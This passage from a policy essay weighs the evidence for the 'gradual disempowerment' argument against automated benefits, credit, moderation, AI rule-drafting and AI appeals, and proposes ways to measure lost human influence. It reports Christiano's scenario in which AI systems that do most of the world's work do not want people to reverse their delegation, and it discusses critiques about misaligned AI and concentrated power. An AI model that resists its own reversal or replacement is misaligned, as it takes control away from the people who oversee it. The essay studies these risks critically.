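The evidence moderately supports the premise that human judgment protects people. Some bail judges did better than a risk tool, apparently because they used facts in the case reports that the tool ignored. But Dutch officials used their judgment to give female students smaller grants, and American judges often overruled risk scores to detain people whose scores favoured release. These findings are compatible with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which requires only that officials be part of the society they govern and refuse the worst orders. The cases in benefits, credit and moderation involve no such orders, so they can't show whether that protection works.

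The premise that machine-friendly norms reduce discretion is well supported for ordinary software. Universal Credit's computer system could not accept an early claim that the regulations allowed, and Denmark made vehicle owners liable so that cameras could enforce a low-emission zone. Discretion often moved to ministers and system designers instead of disappearing. The support is much weaker for language models, which can work with vague standards. Even so, the cost of checking their decisions may lead organisations to prefer rules.

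Most of the evidence shows a gap between the measure and people's interests but doesn't show it growing, so the third premise has weak support. Johnson's loss from each payday clash stayed the same as long as the benefit rates did. Gaps grew where people changed their behaviour, as when mortgage lenders stopped gathering information that investors couldn't see, or social media users learned to avoid a filter. In other cases better data made the gap smaller, as when France created a new payslip figure for its benefits agencies and American lenders began to count rent payments.

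The evidence moderately supports the claim that correction becomes harder. The British benefits department overwrote old payment statements, and agencies that stop recording a fact can't later study how much it mattered. But these obstacles made correction slower and more expensive; they did not prevent it. There is also little evidence that staff lose their skills.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each premise is true of 70% of the agencies for which the previous ones are true. All four would then be true of about 24% of agencies (0.7⁴), and at each of these people would have lost influence over only one service. The larger conclusion also requires these losses to spread from one institution to another and become permanent. The cases show that definitions can spread, as the credit score of 620 did through mortgage software, but they don't show a loss of power spreading the same way.

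In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave one reason why permanence might follow. He imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. In his scenario, people eventually can't reverse this, because almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want them to. No benefits computer or credit score has ever been able to resist its own replacement, so the older cases can't support or refute this part of the argument.

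### Who gained from the older changes

People chose nearly all the changes in the earlier cases, often to save money, as with Australia's new definition of income. This is compatible with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to give up influence through a long series of choices that each make sense locally.

On this evidence, automation has helped some people gain power over others but hasn't taken power from everybody. Robodebt shifted power from benefit recipients and front-line staff to ministers and senior officials, who could have stopped the scheme at any time. The British earnings rules likewise gave ministers more control over what counted as income.

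Courts and voters also reversed some of the changes. Johnson won in court, and after a legal challenge Australia's government conceded that averaging was unlawful. The Labor opposition promised a royal commission on Robodebt before the 2022 election, and the commission began after it.

These successes don't fit well with the idea that people's influence rests mainly on their usefulness to the state. Johnson earned £472 a month and had little leverage as a worker. She won because she could take the department to court and the government obeyed the judgment. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that governments respect courts partly because they depend on citizens' general cooperation. That may be true, but nobody can test it until a state no longer needs that cooperation.

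When officials lose discretion, people can also gain power over them, as with the objective criteria for Denmark's early pension. So counting the vague terms that have disappeared from the law would be a poor way to measure lost influence.

### When AI drafts the rules

In the cases so far, people wrote the rules and software applied them. The US Department of Transportation wants AI to do much of the writing too. ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on internal records and interviews with six staff members, that more than 100 department employees had attended a demonstration of a version of Google's Gemini in December. The presenter estimated that the model could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that rules need only be "good enough," that a first draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that a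 complete draft could be ready for White House review within 30 days.

The demonstration was less impressive than these figures suggest. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law. But another employee said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. Two federal technology officials doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called such claims marketing.

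ProPublica's report is more relevant to whether people can correct bad rules than to drift toward enforceability, which it doesn't show. The officials wanted speed and did not ask for rules that machines could apply more easily. One employee understood the plan to mean that staff would proofread the machine's work. People who write a rule have to think about the cases it might get wrong, but a proofreader on a deadline can more easily miss what isn't on the page. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, leaving fewer experienced people to notice a mistake.

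Members of the public could also lose some influence. American agencies must usually invite comments on a proposed rule, and some already use AI to sort them. A pipeline inspector might write that a proposed test won't work in freezing weather. If one model files this under "cost concerns" and another drafts a general reply about costs, the agency may publish the rule without any official having considered the problem, even though the inspector exercised the right to comment.

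Courts provide some protection because federal agencies must base their rules on reasoned decisions. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026) reports former federal officials' warnings that courts might overturn rules made with AI. An agency that expects to defend a rule in court has a reason to keep people who can explain it. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) also criticises the department's plan, noting that legal and policy experts usually do this work.

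Legislatures are using AI too. Congressional staff have drafted bills with Claude and ChatGPT, and *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reported that the lawyers who had to repair them found the work slower than if they had written the bills themselves. In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates approved an office meant to use AI to help draft and revise its laws. Maggy Krell, a member of California's Assembly, planned to propose a constitutional amendment in December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR (2026).

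The causal link to drift would be stronger if a government used one model to draft a rule, tested it on the models that would apply it, and kept the wording that gave consistent results across those models. The Princeton experiment used this process on rules for chatbots, and it turned a duty to oppose torture into a weaker prohibition. None of the reporting on Washington, California or the Emirates describes this kind of testing.

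### When AI hears the appeals

In July 2026, Meta users who had wrongly lost their accounts could often appeal only to AI, which goes further than the governments in these cases. A company can do this more easily than a state because its users have no general right to an account and, unlike benefit claimants, can usually go elsewhere.

A language model instructed to apply the Universal Credit regulations would probably have rejected Johnson's appeal. It would have read them correctly, since the Court of Appeal also held that they counted both of her wages in the same month. She won because the judges could also ask whether a reasonable minister would have left the problem uncorrected. A model could consider that question too, but only if someone instructed it to, and in this case that would be up to the department whose ministers were being judged. The model could reject thousands of similar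 appeals and still get a perfect accuracy score, because each rejection would follow the regulations.

AI could also make appeals more useful. Many people never challenge a decision because it takes months or because they don't know what to write. A free system that accepted spoken complaints in any language might collect more detail about their circumstances than an official gets from a form. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests. The benefit would depend on whether the system passed unexpected complaints to someone who could change the rule.

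### Power for some people, or for nobody

The most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum. It argues that the convincing versions of their story either rely on misaligned AI (AI that doesn't do what people want) or end with a few people holding most of the power. If AI did all the work, the owners of capital would receive the income, and governments could tax it and share it out. Most people might lose influence, but the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power. The notes give a rough estimate that extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misalignment is ten times more likely than everybody losing power despite well-aligned AI.

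The history of drift supports part of this reply, since ministers and managers usually kept the power that claimants and front-line staff lost. But it also shows that a system can do harm with very little misalignment. Robodebt's software calculated the averages its designers wanted, and the Universal Credit system followed regulation 61. Companies and agencies will deploy most AI, and a system that does exactly what an agency wants can still harm the people the agency is supposed to serve.

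Another objection in the notes is that giving decisions to AI isn't necessarily bad, because well-aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than people. This is a fair criticism of any argument that counts every automated decision as a loss. A Dutch parent who receives child benefit without filling in a form is unlikely to feel they have lost anything, but whether they have lost influence depends on what they can do when the decision is wrong.

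Another objection is that gradual problems leave time to respond, with help from better AI. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up to the original argument, describes leaving the problem to future AI as a common way of avoiding it. The older cases give some support to both sides, since people in Britain and Colorado had time to respond but used it with very different results. Britain corrected Johnson's payday problem more than two and a half years after two of her wages were counted together in March 2018, but left out people on four-weekly pay. Colorado expects to replace its benefits system nearly 24 years after launching it.

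### Resistance and slow organisations

Other critics doubt that society would let gradual disempowerment continue unchecked. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. When new technology threatens people's work or independence, they often organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

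Baseball's players and Johnson's lawyers both resisted in the way Jedlička has in mind. But it is easier to organise against a machine that takes someone's job than against a regulation that costs some people a few hundred pounds a year. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and expects early choices about AI to become hard to reverse. Differences between countries might help more, because voters could see that another government had kept human appeals or used a fairer definition of income.

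The speed of change is also in dispute. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that people and organisations will change much more slowly, and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that in some areas where mistakes are dangerous, the systems in use were mostly simple regression models, decades behind the research. One reason for caution was a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

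Benefits agencies are slow to adopt new technology. Some British payments still depended on computers from the 1980s when prices jumped in 2022. Slow adoption gives courts, journalists and researchers time to find problems before a system reaches everybody. But the staff shortages and old software that delay a new AI system can also keep a faulty rule in use for years.

Adoption isn't slow everywhere, either. AI was doing half of Meta's content review within months of the company announcing its shift to AI-first moderation. If adoption is fast in private companies and slow in the courts and agencies that supervise them, people could lose influence even though the average pace is modest. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by calling for institutional reform and more resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks.

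### A simulation of lost capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is much more pessimistic about institutions. Sahoo argues that future AI will draw governments' attention to visible crises and away from slow, structural risks. Experts on prevention would leave, the remaining staff would rely more on AI, and eventually nobody would have the skill to challenge it. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if governments adopt common safeguards such as ways to contest decisions.

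The simulation uses equations to work out a position about a world where AI is more capable than people at most tasks. It can show what follows from its assumptions, but it isn't evidence that real agencies behave as they do in the simulation. Such results depend heavily on whether lost capacity can be rebuilt.

For example, suppose an agency starts with 100 units of expertise, loses 5% of what it has each year and can't recover once it falls below 50. With no rebuilding, it crosses that line in year 14. A safeguard that halves the yearly loss delays this until year 28 but doesn't prevent it. Now suppose the agency also rebuilds 3 units a year through training and recruitment:

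next year's expertise = 0.95 × this year's expertise + 3

Expertise then falls toward 60, where the yearly loss of 3 units equals the gain, and never reaches 50. A modest training budget therefore leads to a smaller but stable staff instead of collapse. Researchers could test which model is closer to the truth by tracking how many people an agency trains and loses.

### Measurements that could settle more of the dispute

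Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the complexity of legislation. Either measure could mislead if used alone. Software decides most Dutch tax returns, but that doesn't mean Dutch taxpayers have lost most of their influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real conversations, points out that deferring to AI isn't necessarily disempowering. And a simpler law can leave people less room to explain their circumstances, as the 250-day test in the Danish guidance would.

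A more direct measure is the share of appeals decided on facts the original system had no field for, such as an employer paying early because of a bank holiday. Researchers would estimate this share by reading a sample of appeal decisions. Suppose an agency decides 1,500 of 10,000 appeals (15%) on such facts in one year, and 300 of 6,000 (5%) five years later.

That fall would be good news if the agency had added the missing fields, but it could also mean that people had stopped appealing or that the appeal body had stopped listening. To tell these apart, researchers could interview 500 randomly chosen refused applicants from each of the two years. If 60 from the first year had a relevant fact that the system couldn't record, but only 20 from the later year did, the data probably improved. If the number stayed at 60 while successful appeals on such facts fell, people had lost a way to influence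 decisions.

Researchers could also record the time from the first documented complaint about a rule to its correction. They should count corrections to numbers, such as benefit rates, separately from corrections to definitions, such as what counts as a month's income. An agency can fix hundreds of small errors quickly and still take ten years to change a definition, which an overall average would hide. They should also include errors that the agency never corrected, because leaving them out could make an agency that ignores most errors look fast.

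For rules drafted with AI, the key measure is how often public comments change the final text. Suppose comments lead to a substantial change in 30 of 100 rules drafted by staff, but in only 10 of 100 drafted with AI. The difference might arise because the AI drafts were better to begin with. Outside experts could check this by reading the comments on both sets, without knowing which rules were drafted with AI, and counting the sound objections the agency did not address.

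Finally, an agency could test whether it can still decide cases without its software. Each year it would give officials 1,000 past cases to decide from the statute alone, and record the time, the cost and how often they agreed with a panel of experienced judges. If a case that used to cost 50 euros to decide by hand costs 200 a few years later, or if the agency can't find enough staff to take part, its legal power to overrule the software is becoming less useful. Running the test regularly would also give staff some of the practice they need to decide cases by hand.
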